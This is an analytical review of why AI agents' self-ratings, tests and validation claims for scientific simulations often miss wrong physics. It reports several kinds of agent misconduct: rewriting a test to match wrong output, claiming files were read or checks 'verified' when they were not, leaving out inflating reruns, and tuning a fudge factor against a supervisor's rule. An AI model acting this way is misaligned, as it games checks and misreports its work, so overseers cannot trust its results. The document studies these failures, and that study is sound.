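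The blind-test results are fairly easy to reconcile. Chae and colleagues' judges saw only sentences from a fixed list, so they couldn't reward a familiar style or overlook their own mistakes, whereas the judges in the other two studies read complete answers or programs. But Ansari and colleagues' result conflicts with Chae and colleagues' broader suggestion that self-preference may largely be a measurement artefact. Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer, so differences in answer quality can't explain their result.

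The conflict over labels is harder to resolve. The label "your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, whereas a model name does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. The first study's judges also scored one selection at a time, while the second study's judges ranked eight answers side by side. Either difference could matter, but neither study tested them.

An agent that rates its own simulation in the same session is exposed to both possible influences, because it is reading its own code and its record of the session shows who wrote it. Even so, self-preference is probably a smaller problem than overconfidence. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, while the overconfidence in software was 34 to 55 points out of 100. If the bonus is the same for right and wrong work, it also leaves discrimination unchanged, and a user who sees only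 one model's self-ratings can treat it as more overconfidence. Self-preference matters more when an agent has to choose between its own simulation and someone else's. A judge from another model family may remove the bonus without making the rating accurate, as Gemini's 91% for GPT's patches shows.

### When the rating becomes a research report

In scientific work, the agent often also writes the account of what it did. *Agent Laboratory* (2025), which describes an early system of several agents that carried out a research project and wrote it up, compared automated and human reviews of the resulting papers. The automated reviewers' overall scores were 2.3 points higher on average, and they gave 3.6 out of 4 for clarity where people gave 2.4. People scored the papers about two points below the average accepted paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the automated reviewers would have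 put them slightly above it. The automated scores also didn't rise and fall with the human ones, so subtracting 2.3 points would not have corrected them.

Newer agents can judge their own work much more harshly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts, seeing only the finished document and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, and the researchers who wrote the original papers also rejected both of the agents' papers. This is evidence that a self-review need not be favourable, but not that the model can tell good papers from bad ones, because both of the agents' papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything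 would have done just as well.

The two agents had access to several outside AI reviewers, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. When a reviewer criticised the basis of the work, they mostly added caveats and kept the approach. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, but a reader who saw only the favourable review would have misjudged what the reviewers thought.

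*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports more serious overstatement. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average even when nothing has improved.

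Both models wrote in their working notes that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Both reports described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue. However, a reader could have checked every sentence and still missed that the methods did little or weren't new.

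Some reports do contain false statements about what the agent checked. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' final reports with logs of what they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file.

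## Why do an agent's own tests and validation statements pass wrong physics?

Agents nearly always test their code, which should make their approval more reliable than a self-rating alone. Wrong simulations still get through, usually because the wrong code can pass the tests.

### Finite element code that passed its author's tests

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the study in which Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress value with one that matched its own wrong output, provides the most direct evidence. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune gave 15 models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small blocks called elements, calculates how each one deforms and combines the results. The tasks cover metals that harden as they stretch, thin plates that bend, bonded surfaces that pull apart and solid blocks that vibrate.

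The requests left a model unusually little to guess, because each one described the problem and the numerical method and listed the inputs and outputs. A model's code counted as correct only if it matched a hidden reference program on every one of a fixed set of inputs. When the models wrote the code in one pass without running anything, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 87.1% of attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, at 32.9%. Nearly all the models did better here than any model did on the MOOSE requests described earlier, probably in part because the instructions were so detailed.

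Six of the models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. They made 1,020 attempts and submitted code in 926 of them, and 249 of the submissions (27%) were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues classified what had gone wrong with the checking in each wrong submission, and found that the agent had done some checking in every case.

| Fault in the agent's checking | Cases | Share of the 249 |
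| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests covered too few situations | 182 | 73.1% |
| Checks were too general to confirm the numbers | 175 | 70.3% |
| Test and code shared an error | 71 | 28.5% |
| Agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 15 | 6.0% |
| Pass criterion was too loose | 11 | 4.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one submission could have several faults.

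### Tests that wrong code can pass

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for the vibration of a three-dimensional block and tested it only on a perfect cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The code passed these tests but failed the evaluators' test on a distorted mesh. Inadequate coverage of this kind is the most common fault. On such a cube, most of the terms that account for an element's shape are zero or equal to one another, so a mistake in them may not change the result.

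In the same task, GLM-5.2 ran a different set of checks and still failed on a distorted mesh. It had confirmed that its stiffness matrix, the table of numbers that relates forces to displacements, was symmetric, that moving the whole block produced no internal force, and that the volume factor for a unit cube was right. A lot of wrong code also passes these checks. If every number in a correct matrix were doubled, the matrix would be wrong but would still pass the first two. The energy check on the ball without drag failed to find the missing force for the same reason. In 220 of the 249 cases (88%), the agent's checks were too general, covered too little or both.

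Checks written by people can also pass wrong physics. *WorldSolver* (2026), a test of whether agents can write simulations of moving objects, includes a task in which a soft ball should hit a wall, flatten and spring back. In GPT-5.6 Sol's version, almost nothing moved. It still scored fairly well on the benchmark's physical criteria, because none of them directly required an impact, and an almost motionless ball conserves mass and can satisfy a momentum balance.

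Better coverage doesn't help when a test and the code share an error. In a task on metal hardening, Kimi K3 misunderstood a material parameter and used that misunderstanding to calculate the expected test results. Its tests passed, but its code failed four of the evaluators' five checks. Similarly, if an agent mistook a diameter in the specification for a radius, and used it that way in both the code and the expected answer, the two would agree perfectly and the agreement would look like strong confirmation.

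A check can also miss an error because it uses the same list as the code it checks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had agents carry out follow-up studies to published scientific papers. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this checker in later reviews.

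A model's skill at writing code is a poor guide to how much its passing tests are worth. In a separate experiment, Hamdi and colleagues asked the models to write only tests. A test succeeded only if the correct program passed it and a set of deliberately faulty programs failed it. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best coder, but 49.9% of its tests succeeded, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Although GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct code in only 54.1% of attempts, 74.3% of its tests succeeded. On two versions of a plate-bending task, Fable 5.1 wrote correct code every time, but none of its tests succeeded.

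The remaining faults were rarer. In 30 cases, including Kimi K3's rewritten stress, an agent changed a test or explained away a failure instead of fixing the code. Ten of these cases came from Kimi K3 and none from GPT-5.6 Sol. In 15 cases, the agent changed its code after the last test and submitted the new version unchecked. GPT-5.6 Luna did this with a formula for permanent deformation, and the new version produced a negative running total, which is impossible because the total starts at zero and can only grow. In another task, Luna's test allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed. The submitted code failed all six of the evaluators' checks.

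The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models classified the cases. Hamdi and colleagues wrote the category definitions after reading more than 20 of the records, and three models labelled each case independently. The models all agreed on 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. Its decisions raised the share of cases with a shared error to 28.5%, from an average of 23.4% across the three models.

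The judges also knew that every submission was wrong and could see the correct code. This made it easy to call a set of tests inadequate, because any tests that a faulty program passes must have a gap. The categories are most useful for describing where the gaps were.

The sample also contains only failures, so a likelihood ratio cannot be calculated from it. Agents may have relied on symmetry checks just as often in the 677 correct submissions.

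### What a pass is worth after repeated revision

The likelihood ratio is easy to calculate, though, for one crude check, whether the agent's latest run ended without an error. Hamdi and colleagues ran the agents in two software set-ups, one of which rejected any submission that failed this check. All 501 submissions from that set-up passed it, of which 355 were right and 146 wrong, so passing had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

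A similar thing can happen whenever an agent revises its code until its tests pass. The agent removes the errors its tests can detect, so the errors left in the delivered code are mostly ones the tests can't detect. Correct and incorrect programs then both pass all their tests.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured agents' checks at an earlier point, just after the agent's first complete attempt. They studied ten models on 89 general command-line computing tasks. They rebuilt the state of the computer at that moment and ran the official tests on it to determine whether the attempt was correct when the agent began checking it.

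The agents checked 99.5% of their attempts. They passed 90% of the correct ones and 39% of the incorrect ones, so a correct attempt was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. On average, 32% of first attempts were correct, and a pass raised the probability that an attempt was correct to 52%.

This is better than the ratio of 1.1 for the software agents' final tests in *FeatureArc*. The tasks were different, but the timing is probably part of the reason, because a first attempt still contains the obvious errors. In one example, a proof-checking program rejected an agent's mathematical proof and gave the line number.

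The stronger models caught a smaller share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 58%, compared with 63–72% for the six Qwen models. This is probably because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to find. A pass from GPT-5.5 was still better evidence that the attempt was correct than a pass from a weak model, because about half of GPT-5.5's first attempts were right.

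Requiring more checks doesn't necessarily help. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), eight agents had to complete a set of checks before reporting a result, and eight others did not. All eight agents with compulsory checks recalculated their main numbers from saved inputs, but only one of the others did. The experiment found no improvement in the conclusions, although it could hardly have detected one, since fifteen of the sixteen agents made the same choice. The decisive error arose in a part of the work that the checks didn't target. Recalculating a number from the same inputs can reveal an arithmetic mistake but not wrong inputs.

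### A graphene simulation that lost methane for the wrong reason

Agents also vouch for their results by explaining why they make physical sense. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents one such project. The lead researcher, who had studied electrical engineering and had no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer, built a MOOSE simulation of graphene growth using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in some trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in others. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. To make it, a manufacturer passes methane and hydrogen through a hot tube containing copper foil. The methane deposits carbon on the copper, and the hydrogen removes some of it.

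The gas enters at 300 K and heats up to 1,273 K, so it expands about fourfold. In a steady flow with no reaction, the methane should obey

∇·(ρuY) = ∇·(ρD∇Y),

where ρ is the density of the gas, u its velocity, Y the fraction of its mass that is methane and D the rate at which methane diffuses. The left side describes methane carried by the flow. When the researcher gave them no guidance from the literature, both assistants left the density out of it and used ∇·(uY).

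The two versions are equivalent for a gas of constant density, but not for the gas in this furnace. If methane makes up the same fraction of the gas everywhere, ∇·(ρuY) is zero, because the flow neither creates nor destroys mass. The version without density equals Y∇·u, which is positive wherever the gas expands. To balance the equation, the solver has to lower Y in the hot zone, as if methane were being consumed there.

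The error was hard to see because a real reaction would also use up methane, so the false drops in methane looked like the result of one. In one version, the methane fraction dipped by just under 1% around the copper, where the reaction would take place. In another, the flow term had effectively dropped out, and methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the heated zone.

The solver also converged, meaning that it found numbers that satisfied the equations in the file, but the wrong equation has a solution too. Experts who read the models' reasoning for *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark of simulation tasks, found that models sometimes treated convergence as the only criterion of success and ignored physical anomalies.

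Chiang and He recommend running the simulation with all reactions switched off, so that any loss of methane must be an error. After they corrected the equation, the fraction at the outlet matched the fraction at the inlet to within 0.01%.

### Coverage that grew 200 times too fast

A second problem appeared when the researcher added the growth of the graphene. Let θ be the fraction of the copper that graphene covers. Its growth follows

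dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch)/Γ,

where J_dep is the rate at which carbon arrives, J_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. J_dep should contain a factor of (1 − θ) raised to some power, because carbon can settle only on bare copper.

Claude's first version left out this factor and the removal by hydrogen. The second had a reaction attached to the wrong kind of boundary, where it had no effect, a fixed methane concentration where the code should have read the local one, and a unit error that made carbon a thousand times too heavy. The third inverted a formula for gas density. Graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second, about 200 times faster than expected.

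Each time, Claude defended the result with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the gas supplies it. A value far below 1 means the reaction uses up very little of the gas. This is true of such furnaces and explains why the methane level hardly changes, but not why the copper should be covered in half a second. When the researcher raised the anomaly again, Claude gave a more detailed version of the argument, then reframed it to reach the same conclusion.

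GPT used the same argument in its own trials, where a faulty density formula had reduced the reaction to almost nothing. The assistants therefore gave the same explanation for a reaction that barely happened and for growth 200 times too fast. An explanation that fits every outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that a simulation is correct, even if the physics in the explanation is sound.

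The numerical checks passed for more ordinary reasons. A mass balance compares the methane that enters with the methane that leaves or reacts. It shows that the program has kept track of the gas, and a program can keep perfect track of a reaction that runs at the wrong speed. The coverage also stayed between 0 and 1, as it should. But in Claude's code, each time step moved the coverage part of the way towards a final value given by

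R_dep / (R_dep + R_etch),

where the two R's are the rates of growth and removal. This fraction lies between 0 and 1 for any positive rates, so coverage that starts in that range can never leave it, even if the rates are wildly wrong.

A one-line estimate would have exposed the problem. Dividing the carbon in a full layer, 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/m², by the initial deposition rate in the corrected GPT models, 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ mol/m² per second, gives about 880 seconds. Chiang and He estimate roughly 100 seconds, so the factor of 200 is only approximate, but half a second is far too short by either estimate. The cause is less certain, because the main text blames the inverted density formula for the rapid growth, while the appendix says the formula nearly stopped the reaction.

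A much simpler error lasted even longer. GPT set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 m/s when the correct value was 3.45 m/s. The check at that stage used the ratio of the speed in the middle of the tube to the speed at the inlet. That ratio doesn't depend on how fast the gas enters, so the wrong value passed and remained for another thirteen prompts. The researcher could have calculated the right speed from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width. The same calculation at the furnace temperature of 1,273 K gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT had probably used the wrong temperature.

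The researcher's instructions from the literature, such as to include density in the transport equation, reduced the number of prompts needed for the final stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. But Claude had these instructions in the trial where it defended the wrong coverage three times. The instructions specified which equations to use, and the assistant still had to write them correctly.

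Chiang and He describe the corrected simulations as "physically validated". The simulations met criteria such as mass balance and agreed qualitatively with earlier experiments, but nobody had fitted the reaction rates to measured growth in this furnace. Chiang and He acknowledge this and say that the results don't predict real growth rates.

### A physicist checks what Claude had "verified"

Unlike the graphene researcher, who was a beginner, Matthew Schwartz is a particle physicist at Harvard. In *Vibe physics* (2026), he describes spending the last two weeks of December 2025 guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation using only text prompts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account as a guest post.

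The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The standard approximation breaks down at C = 3/4, and the project was meant to correct the prediction there. Claude derived the formulas, wrote the code and compared the results with EVENT2, an established program that simulates such collisions.

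After three days there was a 20-page draft, and its plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been "adjusting parameters to make plots match rather than finding actual errors". This tuning removes the value of the comparison, because a formula adjusted until it agrees with EVENT2 will agree whether or not it is right.

The uncertainty band, which shows how far a prediction moves when a physicist varies certain choices in the calculation, had a similar problem. Schwartz had asked for three standard kinds of variation. Claude decided one was too large and dropped it, then smoothed the curve. The plot looked excellent, but the band no longer showed the uncertainty Schwartz had asked for.

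Claude also offered a comparison that could not have failed. Its code calculated the improved prediction as

improved prediction = singular part × Sudakov factor.

The singular part of the ordinary calculation grows without limit near C = 3/4, and the Sudakov factor is supposed to suppress that growth. With the factor set to 1, the improved prediction equals the singular part, whatever its value, so the comparison tested a quantity against itself.

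Schwartz reports that Claude would say "verified" without having done the check. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to a simpler known form, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

The most serious error was in the formula that everything else depended on. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and had already told Schwartz that it could find no more mistakes. Later steps that followed correctly from the formula would have agreed with it and with one another, so comparing them couldn't reveal that the formula was wrong. Schwartz also missed the error at first and needed hours to confirm it.

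Challenging the model was no substitute for checking the physics, because whether it defends or changes its answer is not good evidence of whether the answer is correct. In the graphene project, Claude answered objections with more elaborate defences. Schwartz saw the opposite tendency, with Claude giving the answer its supervisor seemed to want if pressed for long enough.

The work went much better once Schwartz told Claude which checks to run. One standard check is whether the prediction is independent of an arbitrary energy scale used in the calculation. Another is whether it reduces to the ordinary result in the appropriate limit. Each check revealed mistakes, and Claude could run one in about five minutes, whereas a student learning the method might need two weeks. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the details. They caught some of Claude's errors, but in a few places all three models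 missed the same terms.

Getting the results right took about a week. The paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), contains a new theoretical result that other physicists now use, and Schwartz is satisfied that it is correct. He estimates that the work would have taken three to five months without AI. The final plot looks much like the one Claude had faked, so the plot's appearance was not good evidence of whether it was correct.

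According to the paper's abstract, the results were validated "against Monte Carlo", in this case EVENT2. This is a real comparison with a reference, but EVENT2 is a calculation from the same underlying theory, not a measurement, so the comparison is closer to code verification than to validation in the terms used here. Comparison with experimental data was a separate follow-up project.

### Whether newer models still do this

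These two projects show how false assurance can arise, but not how often. Each followed one researcher, and in the graphene study that researcher also classified the errors. The models date from late 2025 to spring 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Lee and colleagues had nine models each write a follow-up to each of 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, for a total of 135 follow-ups. Scientists had set out what each one had to contain, and GPT-6 Astra judged the results. It found false claims of completed work in 68 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 made such claims in 9 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5 in 11, Claude Opus 5.5 in 2 and GPT-6 Astra in 1.

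GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers as well as the others, so its own score may be too high. That bias can't explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, because neither model is in GPT-6 Astra's family. False statements about finished work seem to be becoming less common.

Weak checking may be harder to get rid of. Lee and colleagues read the full working records of 64 submissions from all nine models. In 58, the agent treated a limited check as proof that a broader requirement was met, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Some of these agents acknowledged their failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, said that its method had missed its targets, then wrote the paper and checked that its experimental records were complete.

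## What can a simulation not confirm when it assumes its key output?

Better tests would have caught many of the errors described so far, but they can't help when a simulation assumes its own answer. An agent might set an engine's efficiency to 40%, calculate how much work the engine does, and then report that the simulation confirms an efficiency of 40%. Every line of the code can be correct, and the user still learns nothing about how efficient the engine is.

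### Simulations as arguments

A simulation works out what follows from the assumptions its author put into it. *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) distinguishes two ways of learning about the world: discovery, which means observing a system or experimenting on it, and inference, which means deriving conclusions from what one already knows. The paper argues that computer simulations are inferences.

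One of their examples is a pendulum of length L, whose angle θ from the vertical obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ.

For small swings, a student can solve a pendulum's equation of motion on paper by replacing sin θ with θ. A computer can instead calculate the motion in short time steps. This takes far more arithmetic, but both methods start from the same equation, so any mistake in it affects both answers.

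Simulations that use random numbers are no exception, even though nobody knows the result of a coin toss in advance. Beisbart and Norton point out that a formula producing random-looking numbers can replace the coin with no noticeable effect on the result, so the coin was not a source of facts about the world.

People can still learn from a simulation they write, because they don't know everything that follows from their own assumptions. *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012) treats simulations as arguments to explain how scientists learn from them. But a simulation's output doesn't support the assumptions themselves. If a program assumes an efficiency of 40% and then prints 40%, it would have printed the same number whatever the real engine's efficiency, so the likelihood ratio of the result is 1.

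Some philosophers reject this view of simulations. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments, but denies that scientists use them or learn from them as they do from arguments. It describes them as "surrogate experiments", which scientists knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. The dispute makes little difference here, because an experiment on a stand-in engine can't reveal the real engine's efficiency either if someone fixed the stand-in's efficiency beforehand.

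### A heat engine with a fixed efficiency

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Its efficiency is the share of the heat that becomes work. The laws of thermodynamics set an upper limit on this share, called the Carnot limit, which depends only on the two temperatures. For a hot side at 600 K and a cold side at 300 K, the limit is

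1 − 300/600 = 0.50.

Suppose a user asks how efficient a particular engine is at these temperatures. The agent's code takes in 1,000 W of heat, sets the efficiency η to 0.40 and calculates

work = η × 1,000 W = 400 W

waste heat = (1 − η) × 1,000 W = 600 W.

The agent reports that energy balances perfectly, that the engine respects the Carnot limit and that the physics is validated. With other values of η, the same code gives these results:

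| Assumed efficiency | Work | Waste heat | Energy balance | Carnot limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 100 W | 900 W | passes | passes |
| 0.40 | 400 W | 600 W | passes | passes |
| 0.45 | 450 W | 550 W | passes | passes |
| 0.60 | 600 W | 400 W | passes | fails |

The energy balance is a *circular check*, meaning that an assumption in the simulation guarantees its result. The code defines waste heat as whatever doesn't become work, so the two always add up to 1,000 W. This would be true even if the efficiency were an impossible 2, with 2,000 W of work and −1,000 W of waste heat.

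The Carnot check rules out values above the Carnot limit, but it permits 0.10 and 0.45 as well as 0.40. If wrong values were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, half of them would pass, and a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 2. In practice the ratio is probably closer to 1, because an agent that knows the limit is unlikely to choose a value above it.

More checks of this kind make the report look stronger without adding evidence. For example, the agent could check that the engine doesn't reduce total entropy. The waste heat carries away 600/300 = 2.00 W/K of entropy and the incoming heat brings in 1,000/600 = 1.67 W/K, so this check passes too. But it passes exactly when the efficiency is no higher than 0.50, so it is equivalent to the Carnot check.

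### Less obvious ways to assume the answer

Anyone who reads the heat-engine code can find the 0.40, but a constant is harder to find in a long program, where it may be in a settings file or be a function's default value.

Tuning a parameter can build the answer into a simulation even when that number appears nowhere in the code. Suppose the agent models an engine that reaches the Carnot limit, except that 200 W of its 1,000 W heat input leaks straight from the hot side to the cold side. The remaining 800 W produces 400 W of work, so the efficiency is again 0.40. If someone measured the leak, the 0.40 is a real prediction. If the agent tried different leaks until the work came to 400 W, the efficiency is still an input, although the code appears to calculate it.

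A test can also take its expected answer from the code it checks. If the agent checks the engine by calculating 0.40 × 1,000 W and confirming that the program prints 400 W, it has compared a formula with itself, as Claude did in Schwartz's physics project. Such a test can detect a typing error in one copy of the formula, but it can't detect whether the efficiency of 0.40 is wrong.

The same problem can arise with synthetic data. Scientists often have to solve inverse problems, which means working backwards from a measurement to its cause, for example from recorded vibrations to the structure of the rock they passed through. To test a method for doing this, they often simulate data from a known cause and check whether the method recovers it. Using the same model to create the data and to analyse them is an "inverse crime", a term the mathematicians Colton and Kress coined in a textbook on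 wave scattering. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) warns that it can make a method's error look smaller than it is.

In the falling-ball example, if an agent puts the drag-free landing speed of 44.3 m/s back into the formula that produced it, it recovers the drop height of exactly 100 m. A ball with drag lands at 34.8 m/s, and for that speed the same formula gives a height of about 62 m. The exact match in the first case confirms that the agent did its algebra correctly, but not that the formula describes real balls.

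*The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) argues that it is still useful to test a method on data created by the same model that the method uses for analysis. In one example, a program has to locate a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Even with such data, the program finds infinitely many possible positions, half a wavelength apart, because the mirror would reflect the same wave from each of them. A measurement at a second frequency can solve this problem. A method that fails on data from its own model is unlikely to work on real data, so failing the test is informative even though passing it is not.

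Wirgin also objects that analysing data with a different model makes the recovered value less accurate. This is a good reason not to choose a poor model for its own sake, but in a test the lost accuracy is useful information, because the real world may differ from the model too.

A common precaution is to create the test data with a different numerical method. *AdjointFlow* (2026) presents an AI method for inverse problems, including seismic imaging, and trains it on data from one solver. When a less accurate solver produced the seismic test data, the results hardly changed. This is decent evidence that the method had not just learned the first solver's numerical errors. But the two solvers differed only in how finely they approximated the equations, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the equations.

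### The factor of 0.27

A tuned number can pass even demanding outside tests. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, in which Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The project took 12 working days and 57 sessions.

The agent had an excellent reference in CLASS-PT, an established program that already does this calculation. The agent's code had to match CLASS-PT on nine power spectra, which are curves that describe how strongly matter or galaxies cluster at different scales. Nguyen had also given the agent a written rule against fudge factors. If the results were off by even 0.2%, it had to find the bug rather than hide the error by multiplying something by a convenient number.

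Sound waves in the early universe left ripples in these curves, and large-scale motions of matter have since blurred them. In maps of galaxies, the blurring depends on direction, because motion along the line of sight adds to it. The agent chose a design that blurred the ripples equally in all directions. Six of the nine spectra were wrong by 8% to 86%, and the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients without fixing the errors. When Nguyen suggested in general terms that the design might be wrong, the agent defended it. Once Nguyen explained which piece of physics was missing and proposed a new design, the agent rewrote the code in one session, and most of the errors fell to 2% or less.

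Two spectra still failed by 1–2%. The agent traced the error to this formula:

P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_ripple(k).

Here k sets the scale, Σ² is the amount of blurring, and the two P terms on the right are the smooth and rippled parts of the curve. The agent multiplied the correction in brackets by a factor α and tried values between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, all nine spectra agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1%. Every test passed, and the agent saved this version as finished.

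The value of 0.27 for α appears nowhere in CLASS-PT, and no derivation from the theory produces it. The agent found it by minimising the same errors that the tests measured. The agent didn't report a breach of the rule against fudge factors, because it treated α as a free parameter in an established formula.

Nguyen asked whether α came from the theory or from the CLASS-PT source code, and the agent correctly answered that it came from neither. Setting α to zero pushed some of the other errors above 1%, which suggested that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was that this formula still used the same blurring in all directions, although the rest of the code no longer did. After a three-line correction, all nine spectra passed without any tuned number, 50 minutes after the agent had introduced one.

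Nguyen argues that the factor suited only one cosmology (one set of values for quantities such as the density of matter) and would have given wrong predictions for any other. This is plausible, but Nguyen doesn't report how large those errors would have been. The project had included tests with other cosmologies from the start, but the factor was found another way. The project is also a single case, with one supervisor and models that Anthropic has since replaced.

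### Can data used for tuning also count as evidence?

It's tempting to conclude that a match is worthless whenever someone has tuned a simulation to produce it. Many climate scientists hold something like this view of climate models. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that it's too strict. (By "calibration" they mean tuning.)

They consider two families of models, straight lines and curves, each with two adjustable numbers. Tuning picks out the members of a family that fit the data best. To compare the families themselves, one averages over all their members:

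P(data | family) = sum of P(data | member) × P(member | family).

The last term is how plausible each member was before anyone saw the data. If one family fits better on average, or if its well-fitting members were more plausible beforehand, the data support that family over the other. The same data can therefore both set a parameter and favour one kind of model.

Steele and Werndl give the example of a climate study by Harvey and Kaufmann, which used past temperatures to estimate how much aerosols, tiny particles in the air, cool the Earth. Models with both natural and human influences fitted those same temperatures better than models with human influences alone, however the latter were tuned.

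The 33 unsuccessful sessions in Nguyen's project support this argument. The agent could adjust many coefficients and still failed to match CLASS-PT, which was good evidence against its design. So a match after tuning can be evidence for a model, if a wrong model would probably have failed to match even after tuning.

By the same reasoning, the factor of 0.27 deserved less credit than the final code. Suppose 5 of 100 equally plausible values of α would have passed the tests. These numbers are invented, since Nguyen doesn't report how many would have. The formula with α then has an average chance of 0.05 of passing, whereas the corrected formula has no adjustable value and passes. The test results therefore support the corrected formula by 20 to 1, although both versions of the code passed every test.

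The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long-running philosophical debate about this. Ronald Giere held that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it, because they "had no chance of refuting" it. Deborah Mayo replied that a class's exam scores are excellent evidence for the average calculated from them, even though that average is bound to fit, because a wrong average would not have fitted. Her criterion is whether a false hypothesis would probably have failed the test. The checks in the heat-engine code don't meet it, because a false efficiency of 0.10 passes all of them.

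John Worrall takes a position in between, that data used to set a parameter support the resulting value only if there is separate evidence for the underlying theory. Suppose a measurement confirms that the heat engine produces 400 W. An agent can match this by adding either a 200 W heat leak or 100 W of friction to an ideal engine. If the user already knows that the engine leaks and has no other losses, the measurement is good evidence that the leak is 200 W. But it isn't evidence for a leak rather than friction, because both versions match it exactly.

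The versions give different results when the cold side warms to 400 K, which lowers the Carnot limit to 0.33. The table assumes that the leak is proportional to the temperature difference and that the friction is constant.

| Version of the code | Work with the cold side at 300 K | Work with the cold side at 400 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency fixed at 0.40 | 400 W | 400 W, above the Carnot limit |
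| Ideal engine with a heat leak | 400 W | 289 W |
| Ideal engine with friction | 400 W | 233 W |

A second measurement at 400 K could distinguish these versions, which is why it helps to test a simulation on measurements not used to tune it.

Climate modellers face a similar ambiguity. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, describe a version of their model that would have warmed by about 7 K if carbon dioxide doubled. They changed how it represents clouds to bring this down to about 3 K, so that the model would reproduce the warming observed since the 19th century. The finished model matches that warming very well, but Mauritsen and Roeckner say that nobody should treat such a match as a purely empirical result, since modellers know the desired answer in advance.

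Mauritsen and Roeckner also examined another way of getting the match. In a simplified calculation, they kept the sensitivity of 7 K and made the cooling from aerosols more than twice as strong. The overall warming was similar, but temperatures from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too low, so the two explanations could be distinguished by the timing of the warming but not by its total. This case differs from the factor of 0.27 because they tuned the model deliberately, documented what they changed, and adjusted processes that exist in real clouds.

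A reader needs to know about such choices to interpret a match. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 climate modelling centres in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target during development and 30% said they did not consider it at all. A match with the temperature record is stronger evidence for a model if the centre ignored the record during development than if it aimed to match it.

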